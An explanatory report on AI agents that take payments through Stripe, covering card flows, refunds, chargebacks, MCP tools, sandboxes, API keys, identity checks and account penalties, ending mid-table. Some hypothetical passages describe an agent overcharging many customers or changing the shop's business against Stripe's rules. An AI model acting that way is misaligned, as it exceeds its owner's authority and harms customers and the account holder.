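# AI agents that take payments from customers through Stripe and similar services

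## How an online payment works and where an agent can act in it

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through outside software, over many steps. Some agents now sell things by working in an account at a payment processor, a company that moves money from a customer's card or account to a seller. An agent can set prices there, send customers payment links and issue refunds. The account is in the name of a person or firm, the account holder, who is responsible for its charges. Stripe, one of the world's largest processors, released its first tools for agents in November 2024 and has expanded them since.

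### A $12 sale from card to bank account

Suppose a small shop in the United States sells a recipe booklet online for $12. A customer opens the shop's checkout page, types in a card number and confirms. The page passes the details to Stripe, which sends a request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the bank that issued the card. Stripe's *Card authorization explained* describes the company as both the processor and the acquirer, the institution that deals with customers' banks on the seller's behalf.

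Stripe's *How cards work* divides a card payment, such as a $12 purchase, into stages. Stripe first checks that the card details are formatted correctly, for example that the expiry date has not passed, but a card can pass this check and still be invalid. Some banks, especially in Europe and India, then ask the customer to confirm the purchase, perhaps with a code sent by text message. At authorization, the bank checks that the customer has enough money and, if so, puts a hold on the $12. NerdWallet explains that the bank's approval or refusal is sent back through the network and shown on the customer's screen. At capture, the money leaves the bank.

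Stripe keeps a fee. Checkout Page's *Stripe fees in 2026* gives the standard US rate for an online card payment as 2.9% plus 30 cents, or 65 cents on $12. The other $11.35 goes into the seller's Stripe balance, and Stripe then sends it to the seller's bank account in a payout. With daily payouts on the standard US timetable, money from a Monday sale arrives on Wednesday, according to Stripe's *Next-day settlement*. New sellers wait longer for their first payout, which Stripe's *Receive payouts* puts at 7 to 14 days after the first real payment, or later in some industries and countries.

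The seller controls only part of an online payment. The seller sets the product and price and provides a place to pay. The customer then decides whether to pay, and the customer's bank decides whether to approve the payment.

### The same $12 after a refund or a chargeback

The seller decides whether to give a refund. Stripe takes the $12 out of the seller's balance and returns it to the card that paid. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says the money can't go anywhere else, so nobody can use a refund to send the shop's money to a new card. The total refunded also can't exceed the original charge. On standard pricing, Stripe charges nothing for a card refund but keeps its fee from the original sale (Stripe's *Understanding fees for refunded payments*), so the seller loses 65 cents.

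A customer starts a chargeback by telling the bank that something was wrong with the charge (the booklet never came, or a thief used the card), and the bank reverses the payment through the card network. According to Stripe's *Disputes and fraud*, the network pulls the money from Stripe, which then takes the $12 and a dispute fee from the seller. Stripe's *June 2025 pricing updates for disputes* lists that fee as $15 in the United States. A seller who contests the claim pays another $15, which Stripe returns only if the seller wins. Stripe has no say in the card issuer's decision.

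| What happens to the $12 sale | Seller's position compared with no sale |
| --- | --- |
| The sale stands | $11.35 up |
| The seller refunds it | $0.65 down |
| Chargeback, seller does not contest | $15.65 down |
| Chargeback, seller contests and wins | $3.65 down |
| Chargeback, seller contests and loses | $30.65 down |

These calculations leave out the cost of the booklet and assume that Stripe keeps its 65-cent fee after a chargeback, as it does after a refund. Even a seller who wins the dispute loses money on the sale.

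Sellers of cheap goods therefore have to judge when to refund. Card networks sometimes warn a seller that a payment looks fraudulent before any dispute begins. About 40% of such warnings on Visa and Mastercard payments turn into fraud disputes if the seller does nothing, according to Stripe's *How disputes work*. At that rate, a seller who waits loses an average of $10.80 (40% of the $27 lost in a dispute), while a seller who refunds loses $12 for certain. The two amounts are close, but Stripe suggests refunding when the charge is no larger than the dispute fee, and every dispute also raises the seller's dispute rate with the card network. A shop owner might now hand this decision to an agent.

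A sale an agent makes in March can cost the account holder money in August, because customers typically have 120 days from the payment to start a dispute, and the full process can take another two to three months. By then the payout has already reached the seller's bank account. If the Stripe balance falls below zero, Stripe can debit that bank account in some regions to recover the difference.

### Agents, tool calls and MCP

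Software has charged customers automatically for decades. A subscription service, for example, bills its customers every month by following a rule that a person wrote. According to Stripe's *Agentic commerce*, a traditional script fails or halts when it meets a condition its author did not foresee, while an agent looks for another way to reach its goal.

A language model by itself only produces text, so an agent needs a way to turn text into action. A tool call does this. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the values that it needs. When the model selects a tool, it writes a request in a fixed format. Other software runs the request and hands back the result, and the model continues from there. Mastercard, for instance, offers agents a tool that creates a payment link for a given amount and currency. For the booklet, the request would look roughly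 like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "create-payment-link",
  "amount": "12.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The result is a link that the agent can email to the customer. Mastercard notes that each such request reaches its payment system as "a standard API call". An API is the interface through which one program gives instructions to another. The processor could not tell from the request above whether a person or a model chose the $12 figure.

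With Stripe, an agent creates a payment link in several steps. *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, Stripe's introduction for developers, gives the example of an agent that is told to create a payment link for $100 and post it to a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service. The developer gives the agent permission to create products, prices and payment links, and to use the Slack tools. Because each step depends on a value from the step before, Stripe keeps its replies short. After creating a link, Stripe returns only an identifier and a web address, so the model has fewer irrelevant values to choose from.

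The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets services offer their functions to agents as tools. Developers who use it do not have to write a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. Stripe runs an MCP server, and the account holder can connect Claude, ChatGPT or another assistant to it by signing in and granting permissions. An agent that works independently can instead use a key, which is a credential the account holder creates for it.

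Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists what an agent can then do, which includes most of the seller's part of the $12 sale. The agent can create the product, the price and the payment link. It can also write and finalize invoices, create coupons, start and cancel subscriptions, and update a dispute. Stripe can require a person to confirm some actions first, including creating a refund but not creating a payment link. This difference fits the way the money moves, because a refund takes money out of the seller's balance at once, while a new payment link takes nothing until a customer chooses to pay.

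### What "without human direction" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three arrangements, and the evidence for one says little about the others.

In some cases a person requests each charge. For example, a shop owner types "send this customer a link for $12", and the agent works out which tools to call and in what order. Stripe's demonstration with the $100 link works this way. The agent saves the owner some clicks, but the owner still chooses the customer and the amount.

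In delegated selling, a person opens and owns the account and is responsible for every chargeback, but the agent decides whom to charge and how much. For example, the owner might tell the agent to sell booklets at a profit and then leave it alone for a week. The agent writes the offers, sets the price, answers complaints, and perhaps lowers the price to $9 for a customer who haggles.

In the most demanding arrangement, the agent opens the account itself. It faces an obstacle before any sale, because the processor must verify who owns and controls the account. An agent can use Stripe's MCP server for part of the setup. It can prepare an application to form a company in Delaware, but the user must review the documents, pay, sign and submit.

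Most of the evidence concerns delegated selling. This includes nearly every business that enthusiasts describe as run by an AI, because the processor account is in somebody's name even when nobody is monitoring it. Whether an agent's work counts as delegated selling or ordered charges can also change without any change to the agent. Many assistants can be set to ask before each tool call, and Stripe recommends this setting. If the owner reads and approves every request, the agent is hardly deciding whom to charge, whatever its instructions say.

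### Taking money and spending it

Much of what companies and journalists write about agents and payments is about agents that buy. Stripe defines "agentic commerce" as using AI shoppers to find and buy products for a customer. When the 2024 toolkit appeared, Stripe said the toolkit could help developers' agents "earn and spend funds", but *Agents Open the Wallet*, a summary from the time, presented it mainly as a way for language models to spend.

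Buying and selling agents carry different risks. An owner can set a spending limit for a buying agent before it starts. In Stripe's example of a flight booking, the developer's program issues a virtual card with a $300 limit, and the agent cannot spend more than that on the card even if it misunderstands the request. With the agent wallets that Stripe (2026) announced at its annual conference, each task gets a one-time card and the person approves each payment. A selling agent first puts the customer's money at risk, and a limit on the agent's own purchases does not prevent this. If the agent promises a booklet that does not exist, the customer pays for it, and the account holder later bears the loss through a refund or a chargeback plus a fee.

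A third arrangement is easy to confuse with both. Stripe's *Introducing the Agentic Commerce Suite* describes "selling on AI agents", which means that a business's products appear inside AI applications and customers can buy them there. The shop is still the seller and may be run by people in the ordinary way, but the order comes through the AI application.

### From the 2024 toolkit to the tools of 2026

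Jeff Weinstein of Stripe announced the agent toolkit on 14 November 2024, in a post that Crowdfund Insider (2024) reproduced. The toolkit was a code package that let a language model call Stripe's functions for payments, billing and issuing cards. It worked with three common frameworks for building agents (Vercel's AI SDK, LangChain and CrewAI) and with any model that could make tool calls.

The Letter Two's *Stripe Releases SDK Enabling Payment and Billing Capabilities for AI Agents* (2024) reported that Stripe called the toolkit "an early exploration" and advised developers to try it in test mode, where no real money moves. Because agents do not behave the same way every time, Stripe wanted developers to measure how theirs performed. The toolkit also covered only part of what Stripe's systems can do, for two reasons. A model with more tools to choose from is more likely to choose the wrong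 one. Leaving a function out also prevents an agent from trying it, failing, and getting stuck halfway through a task.

Stripe released the MCP server next. In 2025 the server's page on npm, a public registry of code packages, still listed a separate entry for each action, such as creating a payment link or a refund. That year Stripe also began working on the buying side, with a checkout inside ChatGPT and an open protocol for such purchases that it developed with OpenAI. Stripe's announcement described the toolkit and the MCP server as earlier steps in the same effort.

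By late 2026 the design had changed. Stripe's server now gives a connected agent a few general tools, including one for searching for functions, one for reading data and one for writing it. With these the agent can use more than a hundred functions without keeping a description of each in its context. This solves the earlier problem of long tool lists but removes a safeguard. In 2024 a developer could prevent an agent from issuing refunds by leaving out the refund tool. A general tool for writing data can create a refund, a price or a subscription, so the limits have to come from permissions and from confirmation by a person.

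Stripe has also softened its advice to stay in test mode. It now invites users to give an agent access to "live account data", and an account holder can grant it access to an account that charges real customers. Stripe still lists these functions under developer tools. Its guide to how agents work with Stripe describes them as help for building a payment system and says they do not handle billing or commerce on their own. That is a fair description of their purpose, but an agent with permission to create prices, payment links and invoices has most of what it needs to take payments for a small shop.

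Leaving an agent in charge of taking payments raises the questions of what it can do today without a person and what stops or limits it.

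## Provider documents: how an agent builds and runs a Stripe checkout

Suppose the recipe shop now wants to sell a subscription, with new recipes every month for $20, and the owner asks an agent to add it to the shop's website. How much the agent can do depends mostly on whether the owner has a working Stripe account. If so, the owner can connect the agent to it in a few minutes, and the agent can start selling through it. Until then, the agent can build and test the whole checkout but can't charge anyone.

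### Test keys without an account

At Stripe's 2026 conference, Michelle Bu, who leads developer experience at the company, showed what had happened a few weeks earlier when she asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add payments to an imaginary business's website. She had not yet signed the business up for Stripe. According to the transcript in Stripe's *Developer keynote*, the agent wrote plausible code, but without a Stripe key the payment form appeared as an empty rectangle. Bu had to stop and sign up before she could test anything.

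Stripe has since added a command that gets past this obstacle. It belongs to the Stripe CLI, a program that people and agents control by typing text commands. Stripe's *sandbox*, the reference page for the command, gives its form:

```sh
stripe sandbox create --email owner@example.com
```

The command creates a sandbox, a test environment in which Stripe simulates payments and no money moves. It requires an email address but no password or Stripe account. The agent can take the address from the settings of Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code. The CLI first has to solve a small computing puzzle, a common way to deter bulk requests. Stripe then sends back two test keys, an account identifier, and a link that lets a person take over the sandbox later. An agent can create the sandbox alone, but it expires if nobody claims it within seven days.

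One of the two keys is publishable. It can appear openly on the website because it can't create charges or read account data. The other is for the shop's server and has to stay private.

### The objects behind $20 a month

The agent next creates the records that Stripe calls objects. The product is only a description of what the shop sells, and the amount goes into a separate object, the price. For the recipe subscription, the agent would send roughly this:

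```json
{
  "product": "prod_recipes",
  "unit_amount": 2000,
  "currency": "usd",
  "recurring": { "interval": "month" }
}
```

Stripe counts dollar amounts in cents, so $20 is 2000, and an agent that wrote 20 would be asking for 20 cents.

| Object | What it does for the $20 subscription | Does it move money? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product | Describes the monthly recipes | No |
| Price | Sets the amount at $20 and the interval at one month | No |
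| Payment link | Gives the shop a web address to send to any number of customers | No |
| Checkout Session | Runs one customer's visit to the payment page | No, but it starts the first payment |
| Subscription | Records that one customer has agreed to this price, and produces an invoice each month | No |
| Invoice | Records that the customer owes $20 for a particular month | No |
| PaymentIntent | Collects one payment and tracks whether it succeeded | Yes |

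The agent has to create only the product, the price, and either a payment link or code on the shop's server that opens a Checkout Session when a visitor clicks "Subscribe". A payment link doesn't require a website, since Stripe hosts the page it leads to. Once the customer has entered a card and confirmed, Stripe creates the subscription, the first invoice and a PaymentIntent for $20. The PaymentIntent triggers the request to the customer's bank, and the payment then goes through the same authorization and capture as the $12 sale.

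A month later Stripe creates another invoice and PaymentIntent and charges the saved card. Neither the agent nor the owner has to do anything, and Stripe would collect the payment even if the agent had stopped running.

With the test keys in hand, an agent can create these objects in the sandbox alone.

### What the agent gets wrong without help

Bu's first attempt had other problems besides the missing key. For the subscriptions, the agent chose a part of Stripe's interface that the company had deprecated in 2019. It never asked where the customers were, and it chose a payment form designed to collect card details, although many of Bu's imaginary customers were in the European Union and might have preferred local payment methods. Bu blamed outdated training data, such as old documentation and forum threads.

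She said Stripe's data consistently showed agents recommending building directly on PaymentIntents even where a Checkout Session would do. Either choice can collect the $20, but with a Checkout Session, Stripe also calculates tax, handles pricing and coordinates payment methods. A shop that builds on PaymentIntents has to write and maintain more of that code itself. An owner who can't read code might not notice the difference until, for example, a German customer asks about VAT.

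Nilofer Rajpurkar, who leads Stripe's products for agents, then gave Claude the same instructions along with Stripe's MCP server and its skills, which are written guidance loaded into the model's context. This time the agent asked where the customers were. She said the United States and the EU, and it recommended Checkout for the payment page and Stripe Tax to calculate VAT. It made its own sandbox with the new command and asked for permission to create the product, and she agreed. She then opened the finished payment page and pressed "Subscribe" herself.

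This was a company's demonstration of its own tools, and Rajpurkar skipped from the start of the build to the finished page. It shows that an agent can complete the process, but not how often agents do. Stripe has built a benchmark to measure that, and independent researchers have also run tests.

An agent that can operate a web page can make the test purchase in the sandbox without a person. It enters a card number that Stripe supplies for sandbox use only, then checks that a subscription appears. It can also create a test clock to move a sandbox customer's date forward, so it doesn't have to wait a month to check that the second month's $20 arrives.

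### Claiming the sandbox

A person has to claim the sandbox. The agent can run `stripe sandbox claim`, but the command only opens or prints a link to Stripe's website, where the person signs up for an account or signs in to an existing one and takes ownership of the sandbox. To get permanent keys, the person then runs `stripe login`. According to Stripe's *login*, this command shows a pairing code, which the person confirms in the browser while choosing which accounts the CLI may use and whether it may use live mode, where Stripe charges real cards.

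Many shop owners build their sites on platforms where they describe what they want and an agent writes the code, so they will never see a command line. Stripe has a version of the sandbox for these platforms. *Create claimable sandboxes for your app-building platform's users* uses the example of Jenny Rosen, an invented plant-shop owner, and an invented platform called Bizbot. Bizbot creates the sandbox for her, and she has 60 days to claim it instead of seven. Each platform can create up to 5,000 sandboxes in any 30 days, so Stripe evidently expects agents to build many checkouts for people who have not signed up yet.

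Bizbot receives several keys for Jenny's sandbox. The finished website uses the publishable and secret keys. Stripe requires Bizbot to work through the MCP server with a third key, which keeps Bizbot's access separate from the website's. This third key has restricted permissions and stops working seven days after Jenny claims the sandbox.

If Jenny claims the sandbox into a new account, she must submit an account application before she can go live. Right after she submits it, Stripe prompts her to copy her products and payment links from the sandbox into the live account. For the recipe shop, this would carry over the $20 price the agent set during testing, so it's a good time for the owner to check the price. Stripe also asks Jenny to install Bizbot's app on the live account. If she agrees, Bizbot can act there on her behalf within the app's permissions, and she doesn't have to copy a key.

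An owner who claims the sandbox into an account that already takes payments can skip the application. Stripe checks all other owners and their businesses at this point.

### Live keys and the August 2026 report

Stripe uses the key in each request to decide whether it belongs to the sandbox or live mode. The owner can use the code tested in the sandbox to sell real subscriptions by replacing the key that starts with `sk_test_` with one that starts with `sk_live_`. The code must also refer to the live copy of the $20 price, because Stripe won't use a sandbox object in a real payment.

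According to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*, any person or agent with a live secret key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts. Stripe now advises against using secret keys for new projects and recommends restricted keys, whose permissions the owner chooses.

Lane (2026), in *Even Stripe Makes You Click a Button to Get an API Key*, reported in August that an agent can't get a live Stripe key without a person. Kin Lane, who writes about software interfaces, has been checking whether well-known companies let agents obtain their own credentials. He found no public API request that creates a secret or restricted key for one's own Stripe account, and concluded that people have to make their keys in the Dashboard, Stripe's website for account holders.

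According to Stripe's *API keys*, a person creates a new secret key by clicking a button in the Dashboard and entering a code that Stripe sends by email or text message. An agent with control of the owner's browser and inbox could probably do this too, because the code only confirms that whoever is clicking can read the owner's messages. The first keys take less work because Stripe generates them when the owner signs up. The owner switches the keys page to live mode, reveals the key and copies it to the shop's server.

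Lane's finding holds only for live keys, because the sandbox command gives an agent working test keys without a visit to the Dashboard.

Some account owners don't have to handle live keys. Stripe's *Managed API keys* describes hosting platforms that create keys programmatically after the account owner installs their integration. Vercel, which hosts websites, is one of these platforms. Its *Stripe is now generally available on the Marketplace and v0* says customers can connect a Stripe account and go from test payments to real ones "without manually exchanging or managing keys". Lane mentions a related preview for Stripe Apps but treats it as out of reach for most developers because Stripe has to review each app. An agent working for a Vercel customer can use Vercel's existing arrangement without going through that review.

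Stripe's instructions for app developers, also titled *Managed API keys*, still require a person to authorize the app before any of these keys can be created. For live keys, that person also needs an activated account. The preview currently creates only unrestricted secret keys, which is a weakness, but Stripe plans to replace them with restricted ones before general release.

Lane also tried Stripe Connect, which marketplaces and other platforms use to handle payments for their sellers. With a platform's key, an agent can create an account for a seller in a single request. But the account can't take payments until someone completes its onboarding, and Lane found that the account's restricted key still had to be created in the Dashboard.

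A narrower version of his conclusion therefore holds. The owner no longer has to copy a key by hand, but an agent starting from nothing still can't access live payments until a person has opened an account and agreed to give it access.

### Connecting an agent to an account that is already live

An established shop can skip the sandbox, the claim and the application. The owner connects an agent to the existing account, usually through Stripe's MCP server, and the agent works with real products and customers from its first request.

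The owner signs in through OAuth, a standard that lets a person grant a program access without giving it a password. The owner chooses which accounts and sandboxes the agent may use and sets separate permissions for each. Stripe ends the connection 14 days after the owner first approved it, however often the agent has used it. An agent connected this way can't run the recipe shop for a month unless the owner signs in again.

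A key has no 14-day limit, so it suits a shop that the owner plans to leave unattended. Stripe recommends using a key that the owner has marked as belonging to an agent. From December 2026, the MCP server will stop accepting ordinary secret keys, as well as restricted keys that lack this mark. Developers who build their own agents can also give a key to Stripe's toolkit, and Stripe then offers the agent only the tools that the key's permissions allow.

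An agent on the owner's computer can use the CLI instead. After the owner logs in, Stripe treats the CLI's requests as coming from the owner and applies the permissions of the owner's Dashboard role. In recent versions, an administrator must first turn on CLI access for the account. A sole owner is usually the administrator, so this requirement protects a company with employees more than it protects the recipe shop.

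All of these methods require a credential from a person. Providing it takes minutes and needs no technical skill, and if the shop's account is already approved, the agent may need nothing else from the owner for some time.

### Prices, invoices and cancellations

Suppose the recipe shop has 200 subscribers and the owner tells the agent to raise the price to $25. The agent creates a second price for the same product and a new payment link that uses it. New customers pay $25, but existing subscribers keep paying $20 until the agent updates their subscriptions. If the agent updates all 200, the shop collects an extra $1,000 a month, and no customer has to go through checkout again.

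An agent can trigger a charge to a customer's saved card through Stripe's MCP server, even though Stripe lists no function for creating PaymentIntents, only for looking them up. The agent can create a subscription or finalize an invoice, and Stripe then creates the PaymentIntent. If the customer has a saved card and the invoice is set to automatic collection, Stripe charges the card.

When an agent connected through the owner's sign-in tries to refund a subscriber $20, it receives a confirmation link and passes it to the owner. The owner reviews the refund, clicks "Approve" and tells the agent to try again. The request expires if the owner doesn't approve it within 24 hours. Stripe's list doesn't require confirmation for creating, changing or canceling a subscription, or for finalizing an invoice. The owner can require it with an approval rule or set the assistant to ask before every tool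 call. An owner who does neither could learn of a mistaken price increase from customer complaints.

Stripe's keynote featured a customer-service agent that Rajpurkar had built and allowed to refund up to $100 without approval. The agent read two emails, refunded one customer $50 immediately and asked Rajpurkar to approve a $250 refund for the other.

Businesses had connected support agents to live Stripe accounts well before these tools appeared. Decagon, a San Francisco company that sells AI agents for customer service, started doing this in 2024 after a client asked for help with cancellations and refunds. According to Stripe's *Decagon AI decreases costs for customer support operations by 65%*, the client gives Decagon a Stripe key, which lets the agent look up a customer's billing details and cancel the subscription without involving an employee. One engineer built the first version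 within a week. Some businesses may start by letting the agent judge only whether a customer qualifies for a refund, and later let it issue the refund too, which only requires widening the key's permissions or creating a new key.

Stripe says the agents cut support costs by 65% at one business and handled 167% more conversations without a person at another. Stripe published these figures to promote its product, and it gives neither the starting levels nor the number of subscriptions that agents canceled by mistake. The case is stronger evidence that companies trust agents with live billing than that agents handle billing well.

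An agent can also change the payment page. In the keynote, Rajpurkar used a prototype that found the checkout in her website's code and let her add fields for a name and phone number. The tool wrote the code and submitted it for her approval. After she accepted it, the new form went live on her demonstration site.

### Hosting and a domain through Stripe Projects

If the owner wants a storefront as well as a payment link, the agent needs hosting and a web address. A person used to have to open accounts and enter a card number to get them.

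Stripe Projects lets an agent add hosting, databases and other services from the command line, while Stripe arranges the credentials and billing. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* explains how this works with Cloudflare, a large provider of web hosting. The owner logs in to Stripe and starts a project. The agent picks the services the shop needs from a catalog. Stripe confirms the owner's identity to Cloudflare, which opens an account if the owner doesn't have one and gives the agent a credential. The agent can then buy a domain and put the site online. Stripe pays with a token, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, Stripe limits spending to $100 a month with each provider.

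The owner logs in, accepts Cloudflare's terms, and adds a payment method if Stripe doesn't have one. The agent can then use the access it has received to obtain the hosting and the domain. InfoQ also lists decisions about merging code among the steps left to people.

An agent can also buy the wrong thing. A viewer cited by InfoQ noticed that the prompt in the companies' own demonstration video asked for the domain superseal.club, but the agent bought superseal.cc. The purchase would have been well within the spending limit. An agent can correct a mistaken price on Stripe in seconds, but Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted by InfoQ, warned that purchases such as domains "do not unwind".

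Permission to buy hosting is also separate from permission to take payments. The agent could put the recipe shop online, with its own domain and a "Subscribe" button, while the owner's Stripe account application was still unfinished. The button would accept only test cards until Stripe activated the account.

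## Provider rules: identity checks and account approval

The recipe shop's owner has to tell Stripe who they are before the "Subscribe" button can charge a real card. An agent can help with part of the form. For example, when an app-building platform creates a sandbox for a customer, Stripe lets the platform fill in the customer's email address, business name and country. But most of the application is about people, tax numbers and a bank account.

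### What a new seller supplies

Under its service terms, Stripe (2026) accepts businesses (including sole traders), non-profits and public bodies. *Identity verification*, Stripe's guide for platforms that sign up sellers, lists the information a US company might have to provide about the business, the person opening the account, and the beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control the company).

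| What Stripe asks for | Owner who trades alone | Company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal entity | The owner, with a business address | The company's name, address and tax number |
| Representative | The owner's name, date of birth, email address and last four digits of a tax number | The same details for the person who opens the account |
| Beneficial owners | The owner | Each owner's name and email address |
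| Bank account | In the owner's name, or the business's legal or trading name | In the company's name |
| Business | A description of what it sells | A description of what it sells |

The tax number is usually a Social Security number. According to Stripe's *Business Rep/Owner Tax ID requirements for US Companies*, a representative who can't get one provides the number that the IRS issues instead. A representative with neither provides a foreign tax number and documents showing that they are not a US taxpayer. If Stripe can't verify the last four digits, it asks for all nine.

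Stripe can also ask for documents. Its *Acceptable verification documents* lists passports and driver's licenses as proof of identity, utility bills as proof of address, and incorporation papers for a company. A person who lives in a different country from the account needs a passport. According to Stripe's *Verify your bank account ownership*, a statement or a canceled check is usually enough for the bank account.

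Adyen, a Dutch processor that serves mostly large companies and platforms, asks for much the same information as Stripe: the legal entity, the people who own or control it, a bank account and a description of the business. Both companies work under the same laws and card-network rules, so a seller can't avoid the identity check by switching between them.

### Money-laundering law and card-network rules

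Criminals can use a fake shop to make stolen money look like sales revenue, so lawmakers want financial firms to know who is behind each account. In a 2021 agreement for Atlas, its service for forming companies, Stripe told customers that the law requires financial institutions to "obtain, verify, and record information that identifies businesses and persons" they serve.

In the United States, the main rule on identifying a company's owners is the customer due diligence rule, which took effect in 2018. It applies to banks and a few other types of financial firm, such as securities brokers. When a company first opens an account, they must identify every person who owns at least 25% of it, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. This requirement doesn't cover money transmitters, which include many payment firms, but a separate rule requires them to have programs against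 money laundering.

Stripe describes itself as "not a bank" in the United States and provides money transmission there through a subsidiary, but it still asks for both kinds of people. In its terms for Luxembourg, Stripe (2024) also required the representative to be a senior manager or to have significant responsibility for controlling the business, which is close to the wording of the American rule for banks.

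In the European Union, payment firms must themselves identify their customers and those customers' owners. Stripe's Irish subsidiary is licensed to issue electronic money, so national anti-money-laundering laws apply to it. A single EU regulation will replace many of those national rules from July 2027. Adyen has a European banking license, so it has the duties of a bank as well as those of a payment processor.

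Visa and Mastercard have another reason to want sellers identified. If a customer wins a chargeback and the seller has disappeared, someone else has to pay. The networks deal with acquirers rather than with sellers, and the acquirer is responsible to the network for every seller that a processor signs up under it. The acquirer for a Stripe account can be Stripe, one of its affiliates or another financial firm, depending on the country and the card network.

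When the acquirer is a bank separate from the processor, the two companies divide the work. The processor collects the seller's details, checks that the business is real and monitors its payments. The bank checks the processor, sets conditions for the sellers it will accept, and takes the loss if neither the seller nor the processor can pay. In some countries the card networks also require a contract between the seller and the acquirer. The owner of the recipe shop agrees to that contract by using Stripe to take cards, and may never learn which bank it is with.

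### Why an agent can't hold the account

An agent could type all these details into a form, but none would be its own. It has no date of birth or tax number and no legal way to get either.

To hold a Stripe account, a seller must be able to make a contract with Stripe, own the money in a bank account and owe money after a chargeback. People can do all three, and so can companies, because the law treats a company as a legal person separate from its owners. Neither American nor European law gives a program that status. If an agent accepted Stripe's agreement in its own name and the shop then lost $5,000 in chargebacks, Stripe would have nobody to collect from.

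Stripe's general terms of November 2025 define the representative as "an individual" and allow only people aged 13 or over to open an account (Stripe, 2025). A 15-year-old, for example, can sell through Stripe if an adult joins the account, accepts the agreement and takes responsibility for what the teenager does there. Delegating sales to an AI agent is similar in that one party runs the shop and another is responsible for it. Unlike the teenager, however, an agent cannot be the account holder and can only work in someone else's account.

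An owner could form a company for the agent to run and have the company hold the account, but the application would still need a human representative and the names of the company's owners. The bank would also run its own checks. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, language models struggled to get through identity checks on their own. An agent can receive stablecoins in a wallet that requires no identity check, but it can't use that wallet to charge a customer's card.

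### What Stripe doesn't learn from the check

Stripe can't tell from the application who will run the shop from day to day. If an owner passes the identity check and connects an agent the next day, Stripe doesn't repeat the check.

Stripe's Console, a preview feature in the Dashboard, lets account holders ask questions about their account in ordinary language and set up agents. Stripe tells them to verify the Console's proposed actions before allowing it to carry them out.

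Under the 2025 terms, Stripe may rely on any instruction given within the account. If an agent uses the owner's key to raise a price from $20 to $25, Stripe can treat the change as the owner's decision. The account holder must also limit access to "authorized representatives", and Stripe didn't say in those terms whether an agent could be one.

Stripe revised its terms of service on 28 September 2026. ConductAtlas' *Stripe terms of service* reports that actions started by AI agents now legally bind the account holder. An AI model wrote that summary and no person had checked it, but the change would be consistent with Stripe's rules for purchases through Stripe Projects, which make the account holder "solely responsible" for each transaction that an agent starts.

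In its explanation of the agreement, Stripe says the party best able to control a risk should usually be responsible for managing it, and gives the seller's keys and passwords as an example. This makes sense for a stolen key but is less convincing for an agent's judgment, because an owner who connects an agent may have little idea how it will respond to an angry customer. Stripe knows even less, though, since it sees only the requests the agent sends.

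In Hong Kong and Singapore, Stripe also has account holders declare that they have not given any other entity rights in the account. An agent on the owner's laptop is not an entity, but a company that runs agents for hundreds of shops is, so a seller who gives such a company broad control of an account could have trouble making that declaration truthfully.

Stripe uses the identity check to establish which person or business it will pay, bill and, if necessary, ban, but the check can't show whether the agent will charge customers the right amount.

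### Further checks and payout delays

Stripe records separately whether an account can take charges and whether it can receive payouts. An agent with a key can look up both settings, and Lane published a short script that does this. Stripe can turn either one off later.

Stripe may ask for more information after a certain time or volume of payments, and it pauses charges or payouts if the information doesn't arrive. For US companies, one threshold is $500,000 in payments over the life of the account. Stripe then asks every listed owner for the last four digits of a tax number, or for all nine digits if the seller holds the account through a platform. The recipe shop takes $4,000 a month from 200 subscribers paying $20 each, so it would take more than ten years to reach that threshold.

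Stripe can suspend an account immediately if the holder doesn't respond promptly to a request for information. If an agent is handling a shop's email while the owner is away and Stripe emails to ask for a passport, the agent can forward the message, but the shop may be unable to take payments if the owner doesn't see it.

Stripe also requires account holders to report changes in their business. An agent told to make a profit from a recipe shop might start offering kitchen knives because they sell better. If the new business exposes Stripe to more risk, Stripe can restrict the account unless the owner got its consent. The same applies if the shop takes payment for goods it can't deliver immediately. An agent could break either rule while charging every customer the advertised price.

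Stripe can respond in several ways:

- It can delay or cancel payouts.
- It can refuse new payments, or stop the seller from taking them at all.
- It can reverse payments and return the money to customers.
- It can keep some of the seller's money in a reserve to cover later refunds and chargebacks.

Suppose Stripe holds back 10% of each sale at the recipe shop for three months. With sales of $4,000 a month, the reserve would grow to $1,200 and stay near that level as Stripe released older funds and held new ones. Stripe sets the terms for each seller and can change them when it thinks the risk has changed. It can also fill the reserve from the seller's bank account or ask for a personal guarantee. A reserve imposed because of the agent's bad record ties up the owner's money even if most of the feared chargebacks never come.

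These powers also cover sellers with "excessive" disputes, refunds or reversals, but Stripe doesn't say what percentage counts as excessive. An agent that overcharges 50 people and promptly refunds them all could therefore still draw Stripe's attention. This is reasonable, because a shop that has to refund a quarter of its customers has a problem even if it is honest about it.

### Account closure and the terminated-merchant list

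Stripe can close an account at any time and doesn't need to show that the seller broke a rule. The account holder still owes any refunds and chargebacks that arrive afterward. Stripe also prohibits anyone from opening a new account on behalf of a seller it has suspended or terminated.

A seller whose account one processor has closed may find it hard to open one with another. Acquirers add sellers to MATCH, an industry list run by Mastercard, when they end a contract for reasons such as fraud or excessive chargebacks. Each entry names the business and its main owners and stays on the list for five years. Other acquirers check the list before they approve a seller, and many refuse sellers on it, though they don't have to. Under Stripe's terms, sellers give up the right to sue Stripe if information it shares with the networks puts them on such a list.

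The list attaches a bad record to a person, which is much less effective when an agent made the decisions. Suppose the recipe shop's agent overcharges so many customers that Stripe closes the account. The owner could have to explain the listing to other processors for five years. But the same agent, with the same model and instructions, could start working for another shop the next day, and nobody checking the list would find it. The penalty still gives owners a strong reason to supervise their agents, but only if they know about it before something goes wrong.

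### Chargeback thresholds when an agent overcharges

Card networks count chargebacks each month, independently of the processor, and put sellers with too many into monitoring programs. The acquirer may then have to pay fees and get the seller to fix the problem. Stripe passes these fees on to the seller unless Stripe itself caused them.

A card network's monitoring program applies only when a seller's disputes reach both a minimum number and a minimum share of payments. Mastercard calculates the share by dividing one month's chargebacks by the previous month's payments. Visa adds together disputes and fraud reports for online payments, so one payment with a stolen card can count twice. Visa lowered its limit for sellers in the United States and Europe from 2.2% to 1.5% in April 2026, as it had announced the year before.

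| Program | Minimum number in a month | Minimum share of payments |
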